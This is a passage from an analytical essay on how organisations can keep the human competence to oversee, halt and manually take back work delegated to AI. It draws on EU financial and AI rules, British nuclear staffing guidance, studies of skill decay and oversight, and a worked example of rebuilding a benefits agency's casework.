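Financial regulators have already written much of this into law. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

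ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's financial markets supervisor, allows a shutdown mechanism to be a combination of switches and procedures rather than a single button, as long as one decision by the firm can withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

Cancelling unexecuted orders would have done nothing about the shares that Knight's router had already bought. Other articles cover more of the shutdown:

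- Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, and the firm must have a process for acting on them (Article 16).
- After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated member of staff re-enables it (Article 15).
- The firm must be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, and must have another way of managing its outstanding orders and positions (Article 14).
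- It must train staff in these arrangements and test them every year (Article 14).

The rules on knowledge are more modest. Under Article 2, compliance staff need "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's trading systems and algorithms operate. They must be in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge, and must either have direct access to the kill function or be able at all times to reach someone who does. Article 3 adds that risk and compliance staff need the skill to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the traders. Neither article requires compliance officers to be able to trade. The regulation relies instead on communication between independent compliance staff and colleagues who know the systems in detail.

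When a firm rents an AI system from a supplier, the people who know the system in detail may work elsewhere. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding, says that a firm should be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. If the algorithm uses AI, the firm should also be able to explain how this affects its decisions. The briefing draws on a 2024 review of the checks that firms apply to orders before sending them. The review found that most firms had built in these checks, but that practice was "not always robust". A legal duty to have a control therefore doesn't ensure that the control works, and firms would learn only through practice whether their staff could carry out a shutdown.

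Outside finance, the EU's AI Act will require that the people overseeing a high-risk system can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. High-risk systems include those public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. These are harder to stop safely than trading systems, because other firms keep trading when one leaves the market, but a benefits claimant has no second agency to apply to.

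### Should shutdown come first?

The main argument for securing shutdown competence before the other two is that it gives people time to rebuild the others. An agency that can stop its AI safely can then spend weeks looking for the fault or months training caseworkers. Without that ability, it will keep sending out wrong refusals, however good its caseworkers are. Shutdown also takes few people, and they can act before anyone understands the fault. At Knight, disconnecting the router did not require anyone who could fill 212 orders by hand.

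The objection is that nobody will use a stop that causes too much disruption. In the earlier example, the AI wrongly refuses 5% of 8,000 self-employed claimants, or 400 people a month. After a complete stop, the overseers would decide 8,000 claims a month and the other 92,000 would wait. Keeping the faulty system running would probably do less harm than stopping it, and the staff would know that, so the power to stop it would give the agency little real control.

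I̶t seems to follow that an organisation should secure a stop it can afford.

 

At the agency, this could mean holding back only the refusals, or keeping enough practised caseworkers for claimants who would otherwise go without food or rent. Both measures also make a full shutdown more credible, because it would do less harm. The objection is therefore a reason not to secure shutdown competence alone, but a much weaker reason not to secure it first.

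Proposals for a general ability to halt AI face the same difficulty on a larger scale. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. It would also have required them to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, so it would not have applied to copies that other people had already downloaded.

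Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, have proposed an international "off switch". Governments would build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, and could build much of this before agreeing on whether to use it.

Halting training is less disruptive than halting models already in use, because no hospital or benefits office yet depends on a model that has not been built. OpenAI could pause training in 2026 while its customers carried on as usual. Halting models already in use would give thousands of organisations the agency's problem on the same day, and they would all be looking for the same scarce staff. The government ordering the halt would need to know which data centres run which models, and which services would fail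 without them.

One way to make a shutdown less disruptive is to require suppliers of important services to keep a tested fallback, much as hospitals keep generators. The fallback might be an older, weaker model or ordinary software. An older model would keep most services going, but it may share the fault that prompted the shutdown, so somebody would have to be able to tell whether it does.

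## What must people know to oversee delegated work, and can they know it without doing the work?

Somebody has to judge an older model's decisions to tell whether it shares a newer one's fault. After some years of delegation, that person may never have made such a decision. Nuclear operators have long had a similar problem, because contractors do much of their work. British regulators call an organisation that can judge work done for it by others an "intelligent customer".

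### The intelligent customer

The most developed definition of an "intelligent customer" is in *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses Britain's nuclear sites. An intelligent customer can tell where and when work is needed, specify it, set suitable standards for it, supervise it, and evaluate the result before accepting it. The capability belongs to the organisation as a whole, and usually several people hold it between them.

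For the benefits agency, knowing when work is needed might mean realising that an AI that reads payslips will mishandle claims from people in a new form of employment, such as couriers paid by the delivery. The AI will process these claims anyway, so someone has to notice the problem before the appeals arrive. Specifying the work means writing down what counts as income for a plumber who earns most of her money in winter. Setting standards means deciding how many wrong decisions are tolerable and whether a wrong refusal is worse than a wrong approval. Supervision means sampling decisions and finding out what each software update changed. Acceptance means little unless the agency can also refuse, so someone must be able to test a new version on claims with known answers and send it back.

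ONR uses the safety case, the set of documents in which an operator argues that its plant is safe, to illustrate how much the customer needs to know. If a contractor prepares the safety case, the operator must be able to check that the contractor used an appropriate method and the correct data. It must also understand the limits of the analysis and challenge it. Inspectors may ask how the operator wrote the specification, why it chose that contractor and how it judged the result. They also expect the operator itself to be able to lead the presentation of the arguments. But ONR says the operator "need not necessarily have the depth of knowledge required" to do the detailed analysis.

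The need to keep a core safety capability limits how much an operator can hand over. This capability is the knowledge, experience and resources that the operator should keep within its own organisation so that it can control and oversee nuclear safety at all times. It includes the intelligent customer and other technical, operational and managerial staff. ONR considers direct employment the most secure source of this capability, but it also accepts contractors embedded in the operator's organisation, and staff on loan from a parent company if the parent cannot simply take them back. An operator that depends on a single specialist must say what it would do if the contract ended. Inspectors consider, among other things, whether the operator's own staff could keep things safe until a replacement arrived.

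The design authority is the part of the operator that understands the plant's design and why it is safe. According to ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025), it records modifications, judges how a proposed change would affect the safety case, and keeps design knowledge usable until the plant is decommissioned. An outside firm, called the responsible designer, may know particular systems in more detail, and the design authority then acts as the intelligent customer for its advice. At Knight Capital, a design authority should have known what the reused flag had once switched on. At the agency, it would be whoever can explain why the income rule makes an exception for seasonal work and which version of the AI first applied it.

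### From contractors to AI

ONR wrote this guidance for human contractors, but much of it applies easily to AI. An operator cannot contract out its responsibility for safety, and likewise an agency should not be able to blame its software for a wrong refusal. The agency could also name the posts that need oversight competence, plan for the people in them leaving, and supervise most closely where a mistake would do the most harm.

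Other parts of the guidance assume that the contractor employs people. ONR expects an operator to confirm that a contractor's staff are as well qualified as its own would be in the same role. Qualifications are useful evidence because an engineer who passes an exam can usually also do related tasks that the exam didn't cover. An AI's test results are a less reliable guide to how it handles unfamiliar cases. A contractor's engineer may also phone to ask whether the specification contains a mistake. An AI could be set up to do the same, but it could also apply the mistake to 100,000 claims a month.

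A model's errors also differ from those of a contractor's staff. If a contractor's 500 caseworkers had to assess irregular income, some would get it right and others would misread it in various ways, so comparing their decisions would expose the problem. A single model is more likely to make the same mistake in every similar file. Its supplier can also replace it between one month's check and the next, whereas a contractor rarely replaces its whole workforce that quickly.

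For reversal, the most important difference between contracting work out and delegating it to AI is whether anyone still has the skill. When a nuclear operator contracts out an analysis, it can look for other analysts if the contract ends, and ONR tells inspectors to consider how easily the operator could find them. ONR can let customers oversee work they could not do themselves partly because somebody else can do it. If every benefits agency delegates its claims to AI, there may be nobody left who can process them.

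### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, which laws and company policies often conflate. Control happens before or during a system's operation and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance. It detects and corrects failures and gives people incentives to avoid new ones. Some oversight is preventive, such as monitoring that alerts a person to an anomaly, but it prevents harm only if that person has some control over the system.

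The agency's staff exercise control when they must approve each refusal before it goes out, and oversight when they examine a sample of last month's refusals, after the claimants have received their letters. Oversight competence, which includes correcting the work, requires some of both. The boundary depends partly on how the system is described. In Manheim and Homewood's example, a manager could describe an automated production line with human quality inspectors either as a machine under oversight or as one system with human control built in. The distinction is still useful because an organisation that ignores it could count a monthly audit as protection against harm that happens in seconds.

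All oversight depends on being able to detect failures. Manheim and Homewood point out that human reviewers miss mistakes either because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding to recognise them. Further review helps with slips, but it cannot make up for missing knowledge. For example, ten caseworkers who don't know that plumbers earn more in winter will all wrongly approve a refusal that overlooks this.

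### Is checking easier than doing?

One view is that people can oversee work without doing it, because checking is a separate skill that they can learn directly. An editor can see that a chapter drags without being able to write the novel, and football clubs hire coaches who never played at the top level. Some checks also take far less time than the work itself. Finding the two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number can take a computer years, but checking the answer takes one multiplication. On this view, caseworkers learn little about judging other people's decisions from the hours they spend entering their own.

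The opposing view is that judgement comes from practice, which people no longer get when AI does the work. Bainbridge made this argument about process operators. The editor has read thousands of manuscripts and the coach has spent years on training grounds, so neither shows that people can judge well without much exposure to the work. A caseworker who decides over 2,000 claims a year learns which medical letters tend to mislead, partly because some of those decisions come back on appeal.

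*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, suggests that whether people can oversee work without being able to do it depends on how the work can be checked. When a bounded check exists, overseeing the work takes less effort than doing it. When the check is unbounded, the checker needs full competence. The paper argues that AI is most useful where no bounded check exists, such as on unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments. It maintains that checkers need mathematical knowledge, which they must acquire somehow, but it does not claim that they can learn to check proofs only by constructing proofs unaided.

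At the agency, a clerk or an ordinary program could check whether the AI copied the figures from a payslip correctly or paid the same person twice. It is harder to check whether three conflicting medical letters show that someone is unable to work. An agency that mostly handles payslip claims could therefore use overseers who have never decided a claim, at least for that part of the work, but disability claims would probably require overseers who have.

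*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats checking work as a separate skill from doing it, and one that seems likely to erode when people don't use it. If this is right, caseworkers moved into oversight would keep their judgement only if they really checked files, rather than approving ones they had barely read.

### What the evidence shows

The strongest evidence that doing the work helps comes from a randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The participants were 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that would write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors in code, reading code and understanding Trio's concepts. Shen and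 Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise code written by AI, and left out questions on writing code.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on finding errors, probably because people working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

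Scores within the AI group varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write all the code averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and solved the tasks themselves averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code scored highest, at 86%. Two people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and because participants chose their own approach, the keener ones may have learned more whichever approach they used. But the result leaves open the possibility that people can learn to judge work by studying it closely rather than by producing it.

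The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment is about never-skilling. It does not show what happens to an experienced programmer who stops programming.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI that does the programming by itself. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a visible check fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Participants who were better at Python tended to oversee the agent more effectively, but those with more experience with AI agents did not tend to fix more defects. These are correlations in a small group,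 but they suggest that overseers need skill in the work itself more than experience with the tool.

Better tools may not make overseers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people verifying the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. With the usual log of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An agency that bought such a display might mistake its overseers' speed and confidence for greater accuracy.

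The evidence on how confidence changes over time is weaker. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed volunteers at a German institute three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Participants attempted four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty, and accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest to 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, their belief that they had the right answer exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points, and their confidence that they could prove the answer was 13.8 points below that belief. Confidence in verifying answers to the harder problems declined over the study. However, the study had no control group or statistical tests, and the surveys did not all have the same participants, so the decline may have nothing to do with using AI.

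### The same accuracy, different blind spots

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* simulates two equally accurate groups that differ in how many of the AI's mistakes they can catch, and shows how such a difference could arise.

The simulation has 25 equally common types of case, of which the AI always solves 20 and never solves the other five. A simulated person can initially solve 10 of the 20 types the AI solves and one of the five it doesn't. In one version, the person works from the AI's answers and learns only about the types it solves. In the other, the person attempts every case before getting feedback, so they can learn about any type. Both versions stop when the person can solve 17 of the 25 types, or 68%. At that point, the person who worked from the AI's answers can still solve one of the five types the AI can't, while the person who attempted every case first can solve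 2.7 of them on average.

This difference follows from the assumption that people learn nothing about the AI's blind spots by working from its answers. It would disappear if they learned about those blind spots equally well in both versions. An agency could presumably reduce the difference by showing its overseers the decisions that tribunals had overturned, although they would still learn nothing from wrong refusals that nobody appealed.

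The paper also considers replacing the AI with one that is equally accurate but has different blind spots. The advantage of having worked independently shrinks with each blind spot that changes. It disappears when four of the five have changed and becomes a slight disadvantage when all five have. An overseer who has learned one model's weaknesses may therefore be less useful after the agency switches suppliers, even though the overseer has not got worse and the new AI is just as accurate.

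### The missing test

There seems to be no direct test of the dispute. Such a test would take people who used to do a job, have some of them only review the AI's work for a year or two, and then compare how many faults each group catches without help. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) concludes that none of the evidence it reviews isolates the effect of a change in practice on people's later ability to detect errors. The closest evidence is a study in which doctors found fewer growths in colonoscopies done without AI after their clinics introduced AI. However, the study was observational, and the doctors were still performing colonoscopies rather than only reviewing the AI's work.

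Gan and Gan also distinguish three reasons why experts may miss a fault: they have not followed the current situation, they defer to the machine, or they have lost competence. The remedy depends on the reason. A briefing can bring an overseer up to date, but it will not restore a lost skill. If someone defers to the machine but can still judge a claim, more training in benefits law would be wasted.

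According to the paper, sensible organisations might let their staff's checking ability decline because extra human skill catches few additional errors while a good automated checker is running, which leaves less reason to pay for that skill. In the paper's numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails. The organisation with the least informative checker detects 86.8% while it works and 75.0% when it first fails. These figures come from assumptions rather than measurements, and the gap between the two organisations narrows to six percentage points within ten periods because retraining starts at once. But they show why the agency should not judge its overseers only by how they perform with a second AI helping them.

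Gan and Gan do not think people must keep doing all the work to stay able to check it. Simulations, independent diagnosis or specially designed exercises might maintain that ability in place of routine production, and an organisation can measure whether they do.

### How many decisions must a reviewer check?

The quality of the reviewers determines how large a sample the agency needs. Suppose 1% of decisions are faulty and a reviewer spots 90% of the faults in the files they read. The chance of catching a fault in any one randomly chosen decision is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009. The chance of catching nothing in n decisions is (1 − 0.009)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one fault, that figure must be no higher than 5%, which gives

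n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − fault rate × share spotted)

The reviewer needs to check 332 decisions, rounded up. A reviewer who spots only 30% of faults needs to check 998. At 12 minutes per decision, the first reviewer needs about 66 hours and the second about 200.

The table also covers the 400 claims from self-employed people that the agency wrongly refuses each month, which are 5% of that group's claims and 0.4% of all claims.

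| Decisions sampled | Fault rate | Reviewer spots 90% | Reviewer spots 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1% | 332 | 998 |
| All claims, with a more accurate AI | 0.1% | 3,328 | 9,985 |
| All claims, where only the self-employed are affected | 0.4% | 831 | 2,495 |
| Self-employed claims only | 5% | 66 | 199 |

A poor reviewer who samples only self-employed claims needs to review 199 decisions, while a good reviewer who samples all claims needs to review 831. Knowing where to look matters more here than being good at reading files. An analyst who has never decided a claim could supply some of that knowledge from statistics, such as refusal rates for each group of claimants. But someone has to think of separating out the self-employed, and a former caseworker is more likely to do so.

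A more accurate AI is harder to oversee. Its faults are rarer, so the sample has to grow, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when those targets are rare. If the fault rate fell from 1% to 0.1% and the share spotted fell from 90% to 30%, the agency would need a sample thirty times as large for the same chance of catching a fault. But it would also make a tenth as many mistakes, so it could reasonably accept a lower chance of catching one.

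The formula assumes that the reviewer has the same chance of spotting every fault. If the reviewer cannot recognise a certain kind of fault, no sample is large enough to catch it. The agency also cannot tell from a single caught fault how common that fault is or what causes it.

Overseers could decide some randomly chosen claims from scratch before they see the AI's answer. If each of the 40 overseers decided ten a month, at 48 minutes per claim, the agency would have 400 independently decided claims a month for 320 hours of work, the workload of about two full-time staff. That is enough for the careful reviewer in the table's first row, and it also gives the overseers practice. It is unclear whether ten claims a month would keep their judgement sharp.

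### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to the companies that build high-risk systems. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
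- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisations must also monitor the systems and, if they have reason to think one poses a risk, suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

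In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the two articles combine oversight with control, since overriding a decision before it takes effect is control. Compared with ONR's definition of the intelligent customer, they cover supervision fairly thoroughly but leave most of the specification to the builder. Gan and Gan point out that the Act also does not say how overseers' competence should be maintained once the AI does the routine work. The agency could appoint 40 former caseworkers in its first year with AI and, ten years later, 40 people who had taken a short course, and claim both times that its overseers had the necessary competence.

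Such requirements may not work by themselves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make flawed systems look legitimate. The Act improves on a bare requirement for human involvement by requiring overseers to have competence and authority. But a regulator would still need to see overseers catch faults before relying heavily on them as a safeguard.

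These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems that the Act lists by their use, including those that judge eligibility for benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A benefits agency in the EU therefore has about fourteen months to decide who its competent overseers are, which will be easier if some of the people who used to do the casework still work there.

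## What does it take to do the work by hand again?

Former caseworkers who oversee the AI are also the first people the agency would turn to if it had to decide claims by hand. But even if all 500 of its old caseworkers came back on the same morning, they could not start without readable records (including the original letters and payslips), software that bypasses the AI, and the authority or, in some professions, the licence to sign decisions. They would also need:

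- supervisors who share out the files, answer questions and settle the hard cases;
- written procedures that match the current law, which has probably changed since anyone last updated the manual;
- an agreed order of priority for the days when they cannot do everything.

A shortage of one of these can leave the rest unused. If the agency's IT department can set up 50 accounts a week, getting all 500 people working will take ten weeks, however well they remember the rules. Some requirements, such as an old data-entry screen, cost little to keep, but planners who count only people will leave them out.

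Some delegated work, such as screening every card payment for fraud in the moment before it goes through, has no manual version because no person ever did it at that speed or to that standard. Taking such work back means doing it more slowly, doing less of it, or giving it to simpler software.

### The nuclear baseline

Operators of British nuclear sites are required by their licence to keep enough staff for safe operation. They have to demonstrate this with a "nuclear baseline", a record of the organisation's structure, its posts and the competence each post requires. *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, tells inspectors to expect the baseline to cover every post that could affect nuclear safety, immediately or much later. This includes maintenance workers and control room staff, and the document warns operators against listing only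 supervisors. The industry's own guide, the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), cautions against including canteen staff, because scrutinising everybody would divert effort from the posts that matter most.

In both guides, the baseline is more than the smallest crew a site can manage with. It describes a "fully capable organisation", which can sustain normal work and cope with foreseeable emergencies. Minimum staffing is a separate, lower figure. According to the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum, a site should know this figure but work at that level only in adverse circumstances, because it is not sustainable. Depending on the plant, the minimum might be enough people to shut it down, keep it safely shut down or respond to an emergency. If a plant cannot shut down, the minimum is enough people to limit and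 control what it does.

The benefits agency resembles a plant that cannot shut down. It can stop its AI, but people will go on losing jobs and falling ill. Suppose 10,000 of its 100,000 monthly claims come from people who would otherwise go without food or rent. Fifty caseworkers could decide these claims at 200 a month each, but that would fill their whole working month and leave no time for holidays, sickness or training.

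Nuclear sites correct for this with a "utilisation factor", the share of working time when people are available. With an invented factor of 80%, the agency would need 63 caseworkers for the urgent claims and 625, rather than 500, for all of them. If every ten caseworkers need a supervisor, its minimum staffing is 70.

ONR also expects operators to look for weak points in the list, such as a skill only one person has, a group of people about to retire, or a post a contractor fills. One person may hold several roles, but the operator must show that that person has time for all of them and that the roles don't conflict.

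The staffing numbers should rest on evidence, such as how much overtime people worked and how large the backlog was at a given level of staffing. This evidence is harder to get once an organisation has delegated the work. The agency knows that a caseworker decides 200 claims a month only because it has records from when caseworkers did so. If it loses those records, it could follow the industry guide's advice to new organisations and borrow data from similar ones, but those may have delegated their claims too.

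Operators must also assess the effect of staffing changes before making them. The industry guide tells them to watch for "salami slicing", in which a series of small changes hides the scale of the overall change. AI makes it easy to cut staff this way. If the agency hands over one type of claim each quarter and lets 25 caseworkers go each time, it will have none left after five years, even though nobody decided to give up manual casework.

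### From 50 caseworkers to 500

Suppose the agency withdraws its AI completely and has kept 50 practised caseworkers. As before, an experienced caseworker can either train three newcomers in four months or decide 200 claims a month. For simplicity, the calculation ignores leave. It also omits the 40 overseers, who would be busy correcting the AI's past mistakes.

If all 50 train newcomers at first, they produce 150 new caseworkers, and the agency has 200 after four months. It needs 300 more, which takes 100 trainers, so half of the 200 train people in the second round and the other half start deciding claims.

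| | Months 1–4 | Months 5–8 | Every four months after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers training others | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Caseworkers deciding claims | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| New claims | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Claims decided | 0 | 80,000 | 400,000 |
| Backlog at the end | 400,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Caseworkers at the end | 200 | 500 | 500 |

After eight months, the agency has 500 caseworkers, as many as before the AI, and a backlog of 720,000 undecided claims. The caseworkers can only keep pace with new claims, so the backlog never shrinks. If they took claims in order of arrival, each new claimant would wait about seven months for a decision.

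To clear the backlog, the agency needs more caseworkers than it ever had. It could assign 50 of its 500 caseworkers to train another 150 over the next four months, while the backlog grew to 760,000 claims. The 650 caseworkers would then reduce the backlog by 30,000 claims a month and clear it about 25 months later, a little over three years after the withdrawal.

If the agency had kept no cadre, it could start only by finding people who had done the work before, and it might persuade five retired caseworkers to come back. If everyone trained new staff, the five would become 20, then 80, then 320 after a year. In the fourth round, 60 of them would train the last 180 while the other 260 decided claims. The agency would reach 500 after 16 months, with a backlog of about 1.4 million. Starting with ten times as many people saves only eight months, because the staff can quadruple in each round.

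These results depend most on the assumption that people who have just finished training can immediately train others. If only the original 50 could teach, the agency would need 12 months to reach 500 caseworkers, and the backlog would be 840,000. If only the five retirees could teach, they would add 15 caseworkers every four months and take 11 years to reach 500, so a group that small is useful only if the first people it trains soon become good teachers.

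The length of training also matters a great deal, because taking eight months rather than four doubles both the time needed to reach 500 and the backlog. If a fifth of the trainees dropped out, the agency could still reach 500 in eight months by using 138 trainers in the second round, and the backlog would be about 774,000. These figures all assume that the agency can recruit hundreds of people as soon as it has trainers for them, which may be optimistic for a public agency.

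### Which claims can wait

In the first four months of this plan, nobody decides any claims, including the 10,000 urgent ones that arrive each month. The cadre of 50 could decide all the urgent claims, but then it would have no time to train anyone, and the agency would never recover. To do both, the agency needs a cadre of 100. Half could decide urgent claims while the other half trained 150 newcomers. The agency would then have 250 caseworkers after four months and 500 after eight.

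Nuclear operators face a similar choice when they are short of staff. They can recruit, move people between jobs, hire contractors, or reduce and delay work. ONR wants them to define explicitly how they would reorder their work according to nuclear safety. Deciding which of the agency's claimants should wait is partly a political judgement, so a minister or legislature should make it before a shutdown. Otherwise, staff would have to make it that week, and they might well favour the claimants who phone most often.

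The agency can also serve everyone less thoroughly so that more people get some service. Suppose 60,000 of its 100,000 monthly claims are yearly renewals, and the law lets it extend these for a year without checking them. The original cadre of 50 would then face only 40,000 new claims a month. If it followed the same training plan, the backlog would be 160,000 after four months and 240,000 after eight. The 500 caseworkers would then clear 60,000 more claims than arrived each month and finish the backlog a year after the start, just as the renewals came due again.

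This is a large improvement on a permanent backlog of 720,000, but if 5% of the people whose benefits the agency renewed no longer qualified, it would wrongly pay 36,000 people for up to a year. The agency should decide in advance whether to ask for the money back, since sudden demands for repayment could leave families in debt. It would also still need someone to handle urgent claims during the first four months.

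### Know-how that nobody wrote down

The calculation assumes that newcomers can learn from someone who has done the work. If everyone who knows how to decide claims has left, newcomers will have the manuals but not their predecessors' tacit knowledge. Examples from nuclear weapons show how much that knowledge can matter, although benefits casework is surely easier to relearn than building a warhead.

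MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons in an important, though qualified, sense. If design stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, much of their know-how would be lost when they died. Textbooks on nuclear physics would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent parts of it rather than copy an old one.

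Part of their evidence is that physicists badly underestimated the original task. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of that growth came from also taking on plutonium purification, but much of it came from engineering problems that had looked simple in advance.

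The Soviet Union tried to copy an American bomb using a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs. The work took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original, and Soviet scientists had to repeat the American calculations and experiments. A lack of tacit knowledge cannot explain the whole delay, because the country also had to build a plutonium industry after a ruinous war.

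American weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook but couldn't. Production workers had similar knowledge. In one process, they had to remove all the oxide from a metal surface before adding another layer, and no instrument they tried could tell when the surface was clean as well as the human eye could. If training a caseworker took five years rather than four months, the agency's cadre of 50 would need ten years to reach 500.

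MacKenzie acknowledges that some of this testimony may be self-serving, since designers were defending their jobs and resisting a ban on nuclear tests. They were also describing sophisticated weapons, and simpler designs tolerate more error. The other countries that developed nuclear weapons seem to have succeeded in their first tests, generally without much personal contact with earlier designers, which is evidence against a strong version of the argument. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi allowed that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

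The United States later had trouble remaking Fogbank, one of its own classified materials. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) needed it to refurbish the W76 warhead, which the Navy carries on Trident missiles. Government auditors quoted by Fox News said the NNSA no longer knew how to make Fogbank because it had kept few records of production in the 1980s and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The old factory was also gone, according to Infowarrior's *US forgot how to make Trident missiles*, a repost of a 2009 press report.

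GAO's audit, *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), found that the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The NNSA spent $69 million on the Fogbank problems. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objects that the audit shows bad management rather than a lack of expertise, because Fogbank was among the programme's highest known risks and the NNSA failed to manage it. The two explanations can both be right, since the NNSA had lost the knowledge and better planning could have made the loss less expensive.

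Better records would have helped, but only up to a point. The weapons laboratories were already trying to write down fading know-how in 1995 (Los Angeles Times, 1995), and this evidently didn't prevent the trouble with Fogbank. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes a better-documented case, a closed plutonium-core plant that left hundreds of boxes of notebooks, welding procedures and drawings. But the people doing a job may not know which details matter. *Curating the Stockpile*, by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, summarises the technical lesson of Fogbank as "It's the impurity, stupid!" Workers who didn't know that an impurity mattered would have had no reason to record it.

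In both examples, people could arguably rebuild the lost know-how with enough time and money. Fogbank production resumed, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which favours disarmament, concludes that the NNSA only had to give the task some emphasis. Mackenzie and Spinardi themselves thought that a disarmed world could reinvent nuclear weapons, though with more difficulty than most people supposed.

This reply is persuasive if the work can wait. The Navy could manage for a year with logistical difficulties, but someone who cannot pay this month's rent needs a decision much sooner. Rebuilding also depends on who and what is left. The United States still had weapons laboratories, working warheads to examine and scientists in neighbouring fields. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that governments would have to dismantle the whole network of materials, competences and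 institutions, and let tacit knowledge erode, to make disarmament as hard to reverse as possible. An agency could do much the same to its own casework by accident if it dismissed the caseworkers, closed their training school and deleted the software they used.

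## How fast do these competences fade, and do they come back?

If the benefits agency has to rebuild its casework, it can draw on two groups besides the staff who have stayed in practice. Former caseworkers may have lost the ability to decide claims (skill decay), and staff who joined after the AI took over may never have gained it (never-skilling). Researchers sometimes treat evidence of one as evidence of the other, but people usually relearn a forgotten skill faster than beginners learn it.

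### Losing a skill through disuse

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles about people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. After more than a year without practice, the average person performed 1.4 standard deviations below their earlier level. If scores follow a bell curve, that is worse than about 92% of people just after training. People retained physical skills better than mental ones, and retained skill at tasks that reward speed better than at tasks that reward accuracy.

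Deciding a disability claim is mental work in which accuracy matters, so the agency's ability to do it without AI is probably of the kind that fades faster. But figures from people who learned a task in a training course and then stopped may exaggerate the loss in people with long careers, such as a caseworker who decided over 2,000 claims a year for a decade.

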